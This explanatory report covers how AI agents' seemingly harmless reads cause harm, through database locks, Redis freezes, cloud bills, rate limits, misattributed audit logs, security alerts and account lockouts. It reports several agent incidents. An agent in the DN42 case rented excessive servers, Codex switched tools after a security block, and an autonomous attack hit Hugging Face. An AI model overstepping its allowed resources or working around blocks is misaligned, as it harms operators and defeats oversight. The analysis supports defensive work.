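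An engineer had run the query to check whether a certain type of event existed in the data. It asked for only one row and used indexed columns. When it seemed slow, the engineer pressed Ctrl+C and went on to other work, but the server kept running it. Meanwhile, each deployment tried to replace a view (a stored query that other programs use like a table), which required an exclusive lock on something the engineer's query was still reading. Each attempt failed, and the next added another statement to the queue. Once the staff ended the query, the replacement succeeded almost at once.

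An agent exploring an unfamiliar database could easily write the same query to see what is there, since a request for one row seems quick. The limit caps the number of rows the database returns, but not the number it examines. If no row matches, or the first match is far down, the database can scan the whole table.

Fritz says the query survived because cancelling in PostgreSQL's command-line client stops only the reading of results. That is too general, because the client normally does ask the server to stop, so it is unclear why this query kept running. The danger is clearer when a harness kills the client at a time limit. The client then sends no request to stop, and the server may not notice until it tries to return an answer. The agent sees a timeout and reasonably tries again, perhaps with a slightly different query, and two queries are now running. PostgreSQL can enforce a time limit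 on a single statement from the server's side, which stops the work itself.

### Reads that delay the cleaning

A long read can also make old row versions build up over time. When a program changes a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one so that queries already running can still see the data as it was. A process called vacuuming later removes old versions, but according to PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming*, an old version must stay while any transaction might still see it.

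Suppose the shop's database changes 1,000 rows a second. During the agent's ten-minute query, 600,000 old row versions accumulate that vacuuming can't remove. A four-hour query, like the one at Render, would leave 14.4 million. These old versions can be in any table, including those the query never read, and they slow down other queries, which have to skip over them.

After the query ends, vacuuming clears the old row versions so that PostgreSQL can reuse their space, but it seldom returns that space to the operating system, so the table usually stays as large as it grew. VACUUM FULL shrinks the table, but it needs an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, which blocks every reader while it runs.

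When an agent sits idle between queries in a PostgreSQL transaction, the transaction keeps its table locks. In the default mode, it also holds up the cleaning if it has written anything. In the stricter modes, which give every query the same view of the data, it holds up the cleaning even if it has only read. An administrator who chose a stricter mode to keep an agent's reports consistent may not expect this delay.

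In the extreme case, the database stops accepting changes. PostgreSQL numbers its transactions and can distinguish only about two billion of them, so it must process old rows before the numbers run out. When fewer than three million remain, it refuses any new transaction that would write. At 1,000 writing transactions a second, a database would use two billion numbers in about 23 days. An agent is unlikely to run one query for that long, but a forgotten session can stay open for weeks.

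### A command that lists everything at once

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory. Websites often use it for data needed on every page, such as who is logged in. It stores each item under a name called a key. The obvious way for an agent to find out what a Redis server contains is the KEYS command, which returns every key that matches a pattern.

Redis handles requests one at a time on a single thread, so a slow command makes every other client wait. KEYS, which finds keys that match a pattern, has to check every key in the database. According to the Redis documentation, it can scan one million keys in 40 milliseconds on an entry-level laptop. At that rate, searching a database of 100 million keys would block other clients for four seconds, and a website that looks up its visitors' logins in that database would freeze for as long. An agent that refined its pattern and ran KEYS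 again would freeze the site again.

Redis's access-control categories for the KEYS command include both "read" and "dangerous", so an administrator who gives an agent every "read" command also gives it KEYS. GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, forbids KEYS in the instructions for its own operations staff because it would overload a production machine. The same instructions forbid MONITOR, which shows every command the server processes and can double the server's resource use. An agent sent to find out why Redis is slow would probably try both.

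The alternative is SCAN, which goes through the keys in small batches and lets the server answer other clients in between. It takes many requests instead of one. SCAN picks each batch before applying the pattern, so a batch can come back empty even though matching keys exist further on. The search is complete only when the server returns a position of zero. An agent that stops at the first empty batch will report that no keys match, even if KEYS would have found some.

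### Reads that wake something up

Many cloud services shut down when idle and restart when a request arrives. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other firms, runs queries on groups of machines called warehouses. By default, a suspended warehouse resumes when it receives a query, and the customer pays for the time it runs.

The charge depends on how long the warehouse runs, not on how long each query takes. Suppose a warehouse suspends itself after ten idle minutes, and an agent checks for new data every nine minutes with a one-second query. The agent's 160 daily queries take 160 seconds in total, but they keep the warehouse running all day. If the agent checked once an hour, the warehouse would run for about four hours a day. Neither the agent nor its owner would see anything unusual in any single check.

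Searching for unused databases can destroy the evidence that they are unused, as searching for unused files can, because connecting to a suspended database starts it. In the serverless version of Microsoft's SQL database, the first attempt to connect to a paused database starts it but fails with an error that the database is unavailable. An agent that records the error without retrying will list as unavailable a database that is running a minute later. It is safer to use the service's management interface, which can list databases or warehouses with their status without starting them.

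### When many small reads add up

Reads that are harmless individually can also exhaust a system together, as in a well-documented case involving a program intended only for monitoring.

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours. OpenAI runs them on large groups of machines, called clusters, which it manages with a program named Kubernetes. In each cluster, a few control servers keep track of everything else. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that engineers introduced a new monitoring service that afternoon to collect detailed measurements of these control servers. The service's settings caused every machine in a cluster to send the control servers demanding requests, and each request took more computing resources in larger clusters.

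The number of requests and the work needed to answer each one therefore both grew in proportion to the number of machines in the cluster, so the total load grew with the square of that number. A cluster with ten times as many machines put a hundred times the load on its control servers. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because only clusters above a certain size were at risk.

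The damage also took time to appear. Programs in the cluster need the control servers to look up each other's addresses, but each machine keeps a copy of recent answers. For about twenty minutes these copies hid the failure while the new service spread to more clusters. As the copies expired, programs could no longer find one another and sent a rush of new lookups, which added to the load. Engineers knew the cause within minutes, but they had to go through the control servers to remove the monitoring service, and those servers were too busy to respond. The engineers shrank the clusters, blocked requests to the control servers and added more control servers, all at the same time, until they regained access.

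Before the launch, OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the monitoring service would use, but not how much load it would put on the servers it read from. Anyone who runs agents could make the same mistake, because their bill shows the model's running time and token costs but not the load on someone else's database. A company would create the same problem on a smaller scale if it started a thousand agents at once and each began by listing everything in the system.

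Public websites have faced a version of this problem since AI companies began sending crawlers to collect text and images for their models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of such crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of the traffic that used the most resources.

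The two shares differ because of where the pages come from. People tend to read the same popular articles, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. A crawler goes through everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, which have to come from the central servers. Counting requests would therefore greatly understate the load from crawlers. An agent doing research for one user reads much less than a crawler, but it may well also request obscure pages, so its requests could put more load on a site than a typical visitor's.

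Smaller sites have less spare capacity. In March 2025 GNOME, a project that develops free desktop software, put a test in front of its code-hosting site that made each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle. Of some 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, about 3 percent passed. The rest may not all have come from crawlers, since a person whose browser blocks scripts would also fail, but there were too many failures for most to have come from people. Because of other programs' reading, everyone who visits the site now has to get past the puzzle.

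### Reads that move machinery

Computers directly control equipment in factories, power stations and pipelines, and some of these controllers were never built to receive unexpected messages. The 2011 edition of the *Guide to Industrial Control Systems Security* (SP 800-82), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accidents caused by such messages. It took these accounts from a 2005 report by Sandia National Laboratories. The guide's 2023 revision has a different title.

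Two of the accidents began with a ping sweep, which sends a brief message to every address on a network to see which devices reply. This is about the smallest read a network allows. In the first accident, the network controlled nine-foot robot arms. During the sweep, one arm whose controller had been on standby became active and swung 180 degrees. Someone was in the room but out of its reach. In the second, staff at a chip factory ran a sweep to inventory the devices on the network. A system that controlled production hung, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made from.

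Both accounts are short and more than twenty years old, and they don't explain what went wrong inside the controllers. Newer equipment may well be less vulnerable. But industrial machines stay in service for decades, and an agent asked to list the devices on a factory's network would probably start with a ping sweep, because that is the standard method on an office network. Sandia suggested getting the list instead by reading the tables where network switches already record connected devices, listening to traffic without sending any, or walking through the plant and looking.

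## Rate limits and the price of queries

Companies that run online services limit how much anyone can read by capping the number of requests or charging for the data. When an agent reads too much, the cap or the charge applies to the account it uses, which usually belongs to a person or their employer.

### One allowance for a person and their agent

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests an account may make in a given time. In the simplest kind, the server counts each account's requests and refuses any beyond the maximum until the period ends and the count resets.

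GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allows a signed-in user 5,000 requests an hour through its main programming interface, according to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*. This limit normally covers all the user's programs together, including those that use the user's access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and apps the user has authorised to act for them.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a token and asks which of a company's 600 code repositories still use an outdated library. Checking nine files in each takes 5,400 requests. GitHub also limits reads from any one part of the interface to 900 a minute, but at that rate the agent can still use up the hour's allowance in under six minutes. For the rest of the hour, GitHub refuses requests from the programmer's other tools, such as a script that publishes new versions of the company's software, even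 though the script may need only three requests.

An agent with a larger allowance can still use up the user's smaller one. On GitHub, some apps that belong to large organisations can make 15,000 requests an hour on a user's behalf. In GitHub's example, such an app makes 10,000 requests and has 5,000 left, but the user's personal tokens have none, because the app's requests also count against the tokens' smaller allowance.

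Strangers can share an allowance as well. GitHub allows 60 requests an hour from each IP address when users aren't signed in. Many offices have a single address for everyone, so one agent reading public pages could use up the whole office's allowance in a minute.

When a program exceeds GitHub's rate limit, GitHub returns either error 429 (too many requests) or 403, which usually means that the user lacks permission. An agent that receives a 403 might therefore report that the programmer has no access to repositories it could have read an hour later. The response also includes the number of requests remaining, so a harness can recognize a rate limit by checking whether that number is zero. GitHub asks programs to wait until the limit resets, and may ban an integration that keeps sending requests. If many customers use the same agent product, a ban could affect all of them.

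Because GitHub reports the remaining allowance with every response, a harness could also stop the agent at 2,500 requests and leave the rest for its owner. This doesn't work for GitHub's secondary limits, which cover things like simultaneous requests and computing time, because GitHub offers no way to check them. GitHub also says it may apply them for reasons it doesn't disclose. A separate request to check the main allowance doesn't use any of it, but can count towards a secondary limit.

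Counting requests also works badly when one request can return a lot of data, so GitHub limits its other interface, GraphQL, by points. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* gives the example of a query for 100 repositories, 50 issues in each and 60 labels on each issue. GitHub counts one request for the list of repositories, 100 for the issues and 5,000 for the labels, then divides the total of 5,101 by 100 to get 51 points. The calculation uses the number of issues the query could return, so an agent that asks for 50 issues per repository to be safe uses points for all 50 even if most repositories have two.

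### Paying for data the agent never sees

BigQuery, Google's service for analysing very large tables, charges by default for the amount of data each query processes. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a price of $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes), after a free first tebibyte each month. Toolradar's *BigQuery Pricing 2026* (2026), a price comparison page, confirmed the figure on 30 October.

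BigQuery stores each column of a table separately, and Google charges for all the data in every column that a query selects. An agent checking what a table contains often selects every column and adds `LIMIT 10` to get only ten rows. On most tables, BigQuery still reads the whole table, so if the table holds 10 tebibytes, the query costs $62.50.

The usual ways to make a query cheaper are to select fewer columns or to read only part of the table. A table's owner can partition it into sections, often by date, so that a query about one day can skip the others. The table below assumes that the customer has already used the month's free tebibyte and that the queried table has 50 columns of equal size and, if partitioned, partitions of equal size.

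| How the agent looks at a 10-tebibyte table | Data charged for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All columns, ten rows, no partitions | 10 TiB | $62.50 |
| One column, ten rows, no partitions | 0.2 TiB | $1.25 |
| All columns, one day out of 1,000 daily partitions | 0.01 TiB | $0.06 |
| An exact repeat of an earlier query, answered from the cache | None | Free |
| BigQuery's table preview | None | Free |

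BigQuery's table preview shows sample rows without running a query. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* advises people to explore tables with the preview instead of queries. An agent can also preview rows through the programming interface, but only if its harness includes a tool for that. Many database agents have just one tool, which runs queries.

LIMIT can lower the cost of querying clustered tables, in which BigQuery keeps rows with similar values together in blocks. BigQuery can stop reading once it has enough rows, and Google charges only for the blocks it read. The agent can't tell from the query whether this will happen, because it depends on how the owner stored the table.

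Caching makes some repeated reads free. BigQuery keeps the results of most queries for about 24 hours and returns them without charge if the same user runs the same query again. According to Google Cloud's *Using cached query results*, the query text must match exactly, including spaces and comments. Forty identical queries on the 10-tebibyte table would cost $62.50 in total, while forty that differed only in their comments would cost $2,500. Language models often write a new comment above each version of a query. Queries also miss the cache if the table has changed since the first query or recently received streamed data, which is common for the busy tables people most want to ask about.

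Google doesn't charge for a query that ends in an error, but it can charge the full amount for one that is cancelled while running, so a customer may pay twice when an agent retries after a timeout.

The number of queries is a poor guide to the bill. Google charges for at least 10 megabytes per query, or about $0.00006, so ten thousand tiny queries cost around 60 cents. One careless query of the large table costs a hundred times that total. Capping an agent at twenty queries would limit the damage to a slow database but would still allow the agent to spend $1,250 here.

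By coincidence, BigQuery would also normally stop the agent after twenty looks. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists a default limit of 200 tebibytes per project per day for these queries. Everyone in the project shares that limit, so after the agent's twentieth look, colleagues' queries would fail too until Google released more of the quota, which it does gradually through the day.

A company can rent a fixed amount of computing capacity instead of paying by data volume. The agent's queries then add nothing to the bill, but they compete with everyone else's for that capacity.

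### How many queries agents send

Liu and colleagues use the term "agentic speculation" for the many exploratory queries that agents send to work out what to do. Their o3 agents sent about 13 queries per run, but only about half the runs ended with a correct answer.

The hints cut attempts at part of the answer by 37 percent, from 4.28 per run to 2.71, but cut queries that explored which tables existed by only 14 percent. On BigQuery, the partial attempts would probably be the expensive ones, since looking up table names reads very little and calculating something reads whole columns.

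The other finding by Liu and colleagues, that often less than 10 to 20 percent of the work was distinct, comes from having GPT-4o-mini attempt each question fifty times without seeing its other attempts. Such attempts are bound to overlap, so the figure describes the practice of running many attempts and choosing the best, and doesn't show that a single agent repeats itself that much.

The overlap still raises the bill, because BigQuery's cache compares the text of queries and would miss most of it. If fifty differently worded attempts each read the same column at $1.25 a read, the customer pays $62.50. Giurgiu and Nidd propose caches that match queries by meaning and that agents working on related tasks could share, but they did not test the design.

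*Sophrosyne* (2026) measured whether agents explore more than they need to. It gave agents tools that described one table at a time, and took the number of tables in the correct query as the number of lookups needed for each question. Agents made up to 65 percent more lookups than that, and raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference. This standard is strict, because an agent that doesn't yet know which tables matter has to look up some that turn out not to. But the extra lookups also made the agents' queries less accurate, so the extra exploration was not simply caution.

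Badertdinov and Golubev's coding agents read more at higher effort, but they also checked their own edits more often, and an agent that only answers questions has no edits to check.

The share of exploration also depends on the model. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark of questions that span several databases, exploratory calls made up 51 percent of the runs for GPT-5.5, 39 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that agents send these calls in parallel to save time. Doing so would not change a bill based on data scanned, but it would use up a rate limit sooner.

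Call counts can also understate the number of reads. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 typically answered a question with one long program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results. A harness would record this as one call, however many queries the program sent.

### What the agent pays to remember

Whoever runs an agent also pays for the model, and it is easy to underestimate how much reading adds to the bill. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a few characters long. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at every step the harness resends the whole conversation, including results the model has already seen.

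Suppose an agent makes n reads, each returning k tokens, and every result stays in the conversation. After the first read the harness sends k tokens of results, after the second 2k, and so on. The total is

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2

If the harness resends every earlier result each time the agent reads a new one, 20 results of 5,000 tokens add up to 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1,050,000 tokens, although the results contain only 100,000. At three dollars per million tokens, the reading would cost $3.15. Doubling the number of reads to 40 nearly quadruples the total, to 4.1 million tokens. These totals leave out the instructions and the model's own messages, which the harness also resends.

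The order of the reads also affects token use. The harness sends the first result twenty times, for a total of 100,000 tokens, and the last only once. If an agent begins by listing everything in a system, the harness resends the list at every later step. The same list would use far fewer tokens near the end. Agents usually explore first, so their broadest and least useful results tend to be the ones resent most often.

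Many providers reduce the price of text that they have processed recently, which is called prompt caching. If resent text costs a fraction c of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to

k · n + c · k · n(n − 1)/2

tokens at full price. With c at one tenth, the 20 reads cost as much as 195,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the original figure. With 40 reads the cost is equivalent to 590,000 tokens, so it still grows faster than the number of reads. The discount normally applies only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. A harness that deletes an old result to save space may therefore have to pay full price for everything after it.

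A query can be cheap to run but produce a result that is expensive in tokens, or the reverse. `LIMIT 10` reduces the token bill by keeping the result short, but on most BigQuery tables it doesn't reduce the charge for the query. Listing PostgreSQL's internal tables takes the database almost no work but fills the conversation. Giurgiu and Nidd note that databases try to minimize estimated disk and processor use when choosing how to run a query, but ignore the token cost of the answer.

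For every agent tested, the most expensive dataset in the benchmark of data questions was the one with 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities. Agents pulled these records into their context to clean and match them. At about four characters per token, the whole dataset would be about 24 million tokens. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered any questions about it correctly, and they got only a few right.

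### A network scan that cost $6,531

In May 2026 an agent ran up a large bill while preparing to survey DN42 (Decentralized Network 42), a private network that hobbyists run and use to practise the techniques that connect the internet's large networks. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It said its user wanted it to join and "create an index of the network" before its key to Amazon's cloud service expired the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

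Making such an index involves a port scan, which sends requests to many addresses to find out which services answer. DN42's members often run scans, and many don't mind them. Members customarily announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and send requests at a reasonable rate.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that an agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. One server would have been enough, since each could handle 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent then submitted its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. The operator found out a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the charge to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing five dollars a month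 could have done the job.

A faster scanner still could not have tried every address. Lan Tian's post discusses the time needed to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ private addresses that DN42 uses. At 20 gigabits per second, a scanner can send roughly 25 million of the smallest useful packets each second, so trying every address once would take more than 10²¹ years. A practical scan has to start from a list of the addresses in use. One member wondered why the agent didn't use the network's registry and route records, which already contain much of this information, unless it wanted to find individual machines.

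The agent's task was nearly all observation, and it was expensive because of the equipment the agent rented to do it, not the scanning requests themselves. The agent's key let it rent equipment without limit. Other people may also have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which Amazon charges for, and another on tarpits, sites that feed an automated reader endless text to waste its time and tokens. An agent can't assume that the cost of each read will stay the same when it reads among people who dislike its presence.

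DN42 banned the agent and made a rule that only real people may take part. According to chat logs that Lan Tian published, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

### Bills that arrive after the spending

The operator's first warning was the card charge. AWS has a budget tool that sends an alert when spending passes a set amount, but it relies on billing data that arrives late. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may exceed the threshold before it can notify them. InfoQ reports that the underlying cost data can be up to 24 hours late.

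The loss from a delayed billing alert is proportional to the rate of spending. If the DN42 agent spent evenly over 24 hours, it spent about $272 an hour and would have passed a $50 alert threshold after eleven minutes. If the next billing update came eight hours later, the agent would have spent about $2,200 by then, or about $3,300 after twelve hours, even if the update included all spending up to that moment. Someone who starts servers by hand and spends $2 an hour would spend $24 in the same twelve hours. The delay was tolerable when only people were spending, because they rarely spent much before the alert arrived.

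If someone had raised the daily quota, an agent could run the forty queries on the 10-tebibyte table within minutes, long before any budget alert. The owner would learn of the charges only afterward, so preventing them requires a limit that applies before a query runs.

Information that could serve as a warning is often available long before the bill. Amazon's activity log records requests to start servers within minutes, as InfoQ points out, so an alert on those requests would have reached the DN42 operator while the first servers were starting. BigQuery's query statistics include the amount of data processed, which a harness could multiply by the price to show the cost next to the rows. If the harness passes on only the rows, the model gets the same ten-row answer whether the query cost a cent or $62.50, and nothing in the result would prompt it to query differently next time.

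Some companies have shortened the delay. Snowflake, which bills for the time its machines run, announced in *Cost management* (2025) that customers could have their budgets updated every hour. The hourly setting uses more computing, which customers also pay for.

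## Access logs, security alerts and account lockouts

Amazon's activity log, which could have warned the DN42 operator within minutes, also records many reads. It is an audit log, a record of who accessed what and when, which an organisation keeps for later review. An entry rarely harms anyone by itself, but problems arise when it attributes the read to the wrong person or when security software treats the read as the start of a break-in.

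### What an audit log records about a read

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, Amazon's CloudTrail log is on by default and keeps the past 90 days of "management events", which customers can search and download but cannot change. Management events are operations on an account's resources and settings, such as creating a user or changing a permission. Each entry shows the request, its time and where it came from. The history now also includes reads, so asking for a list of servers or a description of a database leaves an entry (AWS 2018).

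Operations on the contents of an account, such as downloading a file from S3, are "data events". AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail does not log these unless the customer turns on logging for them and pays extra. If an agent lists a company's storage areas and then downloads 5,000 files from one of them, the log will by default show the request for the list but none of the downloads.

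cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail* describes a leak of AWS credentials after which the log showed that nobody had used them to modify the company's systems, but couldn't show whether anyone had downloaded sensitive files. The post attributes this gap to the price of logging, which it gives as $0.10 per 100,000 data events. At that rate, logging the agent's 5,000 downloads would cost half a cent, but a company whose website serves a billion files a month would pay $1,000 a month to log everything. AWS lets customers choose which events to log, so an owner who wants to check afterwards what an agent saw could turn on logging for only the sensitive files before the agent starts.

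eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the US federal rule for electronic health information, requires organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold it and to give each user a unique name or number. It allows access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so it covers agents as well as nurses. The rule doesn't list the events that a log must contain. Chan Robles' *45 C.F.R. Subpart C*, a copy of the wider regulations, also requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly. Opening a patient's chart may therefore lead someone to ask for an explanation months later, even if the chart is unchanged.

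### When the log shows the wrong reader

CloudTrail uses the credentials on a request to identify who made it. In an example from AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a request made with the credentials of a user named Alice is logged under the user name Alice. If Alice had given her key to an agent, the agent's requests would be logged under the same name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) says more generally that an agent's action with a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person's own action in every later log.

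Suppose a nurse asks an agent which patients have missed a follow-up appointment. The agent signs in as the nurse and opens 300 charts in four minutes, including one that belongs to the nurse's neighbour. Anyone reviewing the access log will see that the nurse opened the neighbour's chart, and the nurse can't easily prove that they never saw it. Opening 75 charts a minute would suggest a program, but if the agent had opened only six charts, there would be no such clue. The same uncertainty could let a dishonest employee look up a neighbour and blame the agent.

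This situation seems to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations said they couldn't clearly tell AI agents from humans. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports from the same survey that 31 percent let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43 percent use shared service accounts, with some doing both. Shared accounts make it even harder to tell who did what, because many programs may use the same one. The survey covered more than 200 organisations, according to Aembit, which published it with the Alliance and sells software for managing this kind of access. The figures reflect what respondents believe about their own logs, which nobody tested.

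*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent, so that the log shows who authorised a read and which agent carried it out.

When an agent reads a system that belongs to someone else, the system's owner and the model's provider each have only part of the record. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the affected service can see the account, the network traffic and the harmful actions, but not which company's model was responsible or in which session. The provider has detailed logs linked to accounts, but no efficient way to find the right session among the many it runs at once. In 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Human attackers are also hard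 to trace, but an agent can act on many outside systems much faster than a person can, sometimes without its operator intending any harm.

### Why reading looks like an intrusion

Security software also searches logs for signs of an attack as the entries arrive. An intruder with a newly stolen password usually knows as little about the system as an agent that has just started work, so both begin by finding out what is there.

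AWS's GuardDuty service looks for signs of an attack. AWS's guide *GuardDuty IAM finding types* associates requests that get, describe or list resources with the discovery stage of an attack, when an adversary is working out whether a system is vulnerable to a larger one. GuardDuty gives these findings low severity by default. It classifies requests for stored passwords and keys as credential access and rates them medium.

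GuardDuty raises these findings only when a machine-learning model classifies a request as unusual, based on factors such as the user, the location and the type of request. In an AWS example, a user listed database tables and requested details about copies of databases. The user didn't normally make such requests, and they came from a network that was unusual for everyone in the account. An agent could easily match this pattern. If a programmer who normally only uploads files asks an agent to inventory the company's databases, the requests will be new for that programmer and may come from the agent provider's servers.

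The alert will then show the programmer's name. According to GuardDuty's guidance, unexpected activity may mean the credentials are compromised, so a careful security team may disable the programmer's key while it investigates.

### One week of blocked activity

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes what the company's security software detected on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. The software watches how programs behave, blocks some actions and silently records others. The analysis covers activity that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex started, directly or through other programs. Sophos grouped the rules this activity triggered by the attacker's tactic each rule is meant to catch, then counted the different machines in each category.

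| Tactic | Share of hits on blocking rules | Share of hits on silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (getting at stored passwords and keys) | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution (running code in suspicious ways) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with an outside machine) | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The credential rule with the most blocking hits, 42.6 percent of the category, stops programs from decrypting login data saved in a browser. GStack, an add-on for coding agents, was one cause because it decrypts this data to operate the browser. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless but still considered the block correct. In another case, Claude Code ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the credentials stored in Windows. The command only reads information, but Sophos remarks that it would be enough on its own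 to get a security analyst on a call.

A block can also make an agent look more like an attacker. When Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's own website with certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse, Sophos blocked it. Over the next ten minutes Codex tried several variations, then switched to another such tool, bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos comments that switching methods like this used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

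The figures come from one company's customers in one week. Sophos gives neither the number of machines nor a rate per agent, so 56.2 percent could mean fifty machines or fifty thousand, and it doesn't show how often an agent sets off an alarm. Because Sophos counted machines, a computer with one blocked action counts the same as one with five hundred. Sophos says that the shift "is not large yet" and calls its data a "first-pass, short signal dump". Still, the most common reason Sophos blocked an agent's activity on these machines was an attempt to access credentials.

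Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known agents but wants others to keep firing, because the activity they detect is risky whether a person or an agent starts it. The Hacker News, a trade publication, suggests relaxing rules about how an agent runs commands, for example when a known agent's process started them, but keeping the rules about reading stored passwords. This seems right, because an attacker who hijacks an agent acts through the same trusted process, so an exception for that process would cover the attacker too.

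### What an ambiguous alert costs

Elastic, another security company, investigated alerts from July 2026 on a developer's Mac. A Claude Code session had set up a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. It had also logged in through a public address, fetched spending figures and installed a small program to keep the tunnel open. Elastic's analysts reconstructed several days of activity but couldn't tell whether it was a developer managing a private dashboard or something worse.

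One of the rules that fired in this case responds whenever an AI tool starts another program, so running `git status`, which can make a commit fail, can also add an entry to a security team's records. Elastic treats this rule as background that helps analysts interpret other alerts, and advises against automatically closing serious alerts just because a known agent was involved. Its analysts had to compare addresses, commands, files and process histories, and they didn't reach a verdict. Elastic doesn't say how many hours the investigation took.

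### Files and keys that exist only to raise an alarm

Some of the most trusted alerts come from decoys. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoys as a defence against attacking agents, explains that a system with no real purpose has no legitimate visitors, so any contact with it is suspect. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four kinds of planted data: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and false credentials.

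Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a decoy aimed at agents. The owner places a settings file in a code repository, in the format that coding tools use to find MCP servers. If an agent's software follows the file, it connects to Thinkst's server and requests a list of available tools. The agent may then call one, such as `fetch_kubeconfig`, which appears to offer credentials for managing a company's servers. The owner chooses whether to receive an alert when something connects or only when it calls a tool. The alert includes the network address, the kind of request and, for a call, the name of the tool.

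Thinkst recommends the connection setting for organisations that don't use MCP. This setting is more likely to flag a harmless agent, because a harness may connect to a listed server at startup, before the model has chosen to do anything, whereas a tool call reflects a choice by the model.

Grafana Labs, a software company, reports that an attacker stole a set of secrets and used a program to check which keys worked. For each AWS key, the program sent a request called GetCallerIdentity, which only returns whose key it is. The company had planted one of the keys as a decoy, and checking it immediately triggered an alert in the company's chat. The response team opened an incident, and people from several teams joined to contain it. From the alert, the team could also tell exactly where the attacker had got in.

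That alarm was genuine, but an agent with an ordinary task could cause the same response. It would naturally send a GetCallerIdentity request to check whether a key it had found in an old settings file still worked. Grafana Labs also advises replacing a triggered decoy immediately, so a false alarm takes people's time and requires a new decoy.

False alarms also make later alarms less informative. Suppose a company's decoys raise one alert a year, and it is always genuine. The company then gives a hundred employees agents, and each agent touches a decoy once every five years on average. That adds 20 false alarms a year, so only one alert in 21 is genuine. Staff who are used to false alarms will probably respond more slowly to a genuine one.

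### How exploration locks out the owner

An agent that fails to sign in learns that the password is wrong, but the attempt also counts towards a limit. Microsoft's Entra service, which companies use to manage employees' accounts, locks an account by default after 10 failed attempts, or after 3 for US government customers. The first lockout lasts one minute. Another failure after that locks the account again, and the lockouts get longer at a rate Microsoft keeps secret so that attackers can't plan around it.

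Entra tracks the last three wrong passwords and doesn't count repeats of them, so an agent that keeps trying one outdated password won't normally lock the account. An agent that searches old notes and settings files and tries each password it finds is a greater risk, because ten different wrong passwords would reach the limit. Repeats do count for organisations that check passwords on their own servers through what Microsoft calls pass-through authentication, so ten tries of a single old password could be enough to lock the account.

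Microsoft counts failed sign-ins separately for familiar and unfamiliar locations. An agent on a distant server might therefore lock out only sign-ins from unfamiliar locations, and the owner could still sign in at the office. An agent on the owner's laptop would use up the owner's attempts. A run of lockouts can also trigger a security alert. Elastic's detection rule *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected* has high severity because password guessing produces the same pattern.

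When people share an account, one person's failed logins can lock out everyone else. VMware warns of this for one of its security products, which locks an account after seven consecutive failures within 15 minutes. During the lockout, even the correct password doesn't work.

Some systems block the machine instead of the account. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, from the university's computer science laboratory, explains that signing in to its servers requires a person to approve the connection through a separate service. An agent that doesn't know this tends to treat the failure as temporary and retry. After repeated failures, the laboratory's software blocks the machine's network address for two minutes, and each further block lasts twice as long. If an agent earns a new block as soon as the old one ends, the nth block lasts 2ⁿ minutes and the total is

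2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

After five blocks the machine has been shut out for a total of 62 minutes, and after ten for 2,046 minutes, or about 34 hours. Everyone who shares its address, which can be a whole office, is shut out too. Long tasks run into the same problem later, when the laboratory's sign-in credentials expire, because this looks to an agent like another failed sign-in.

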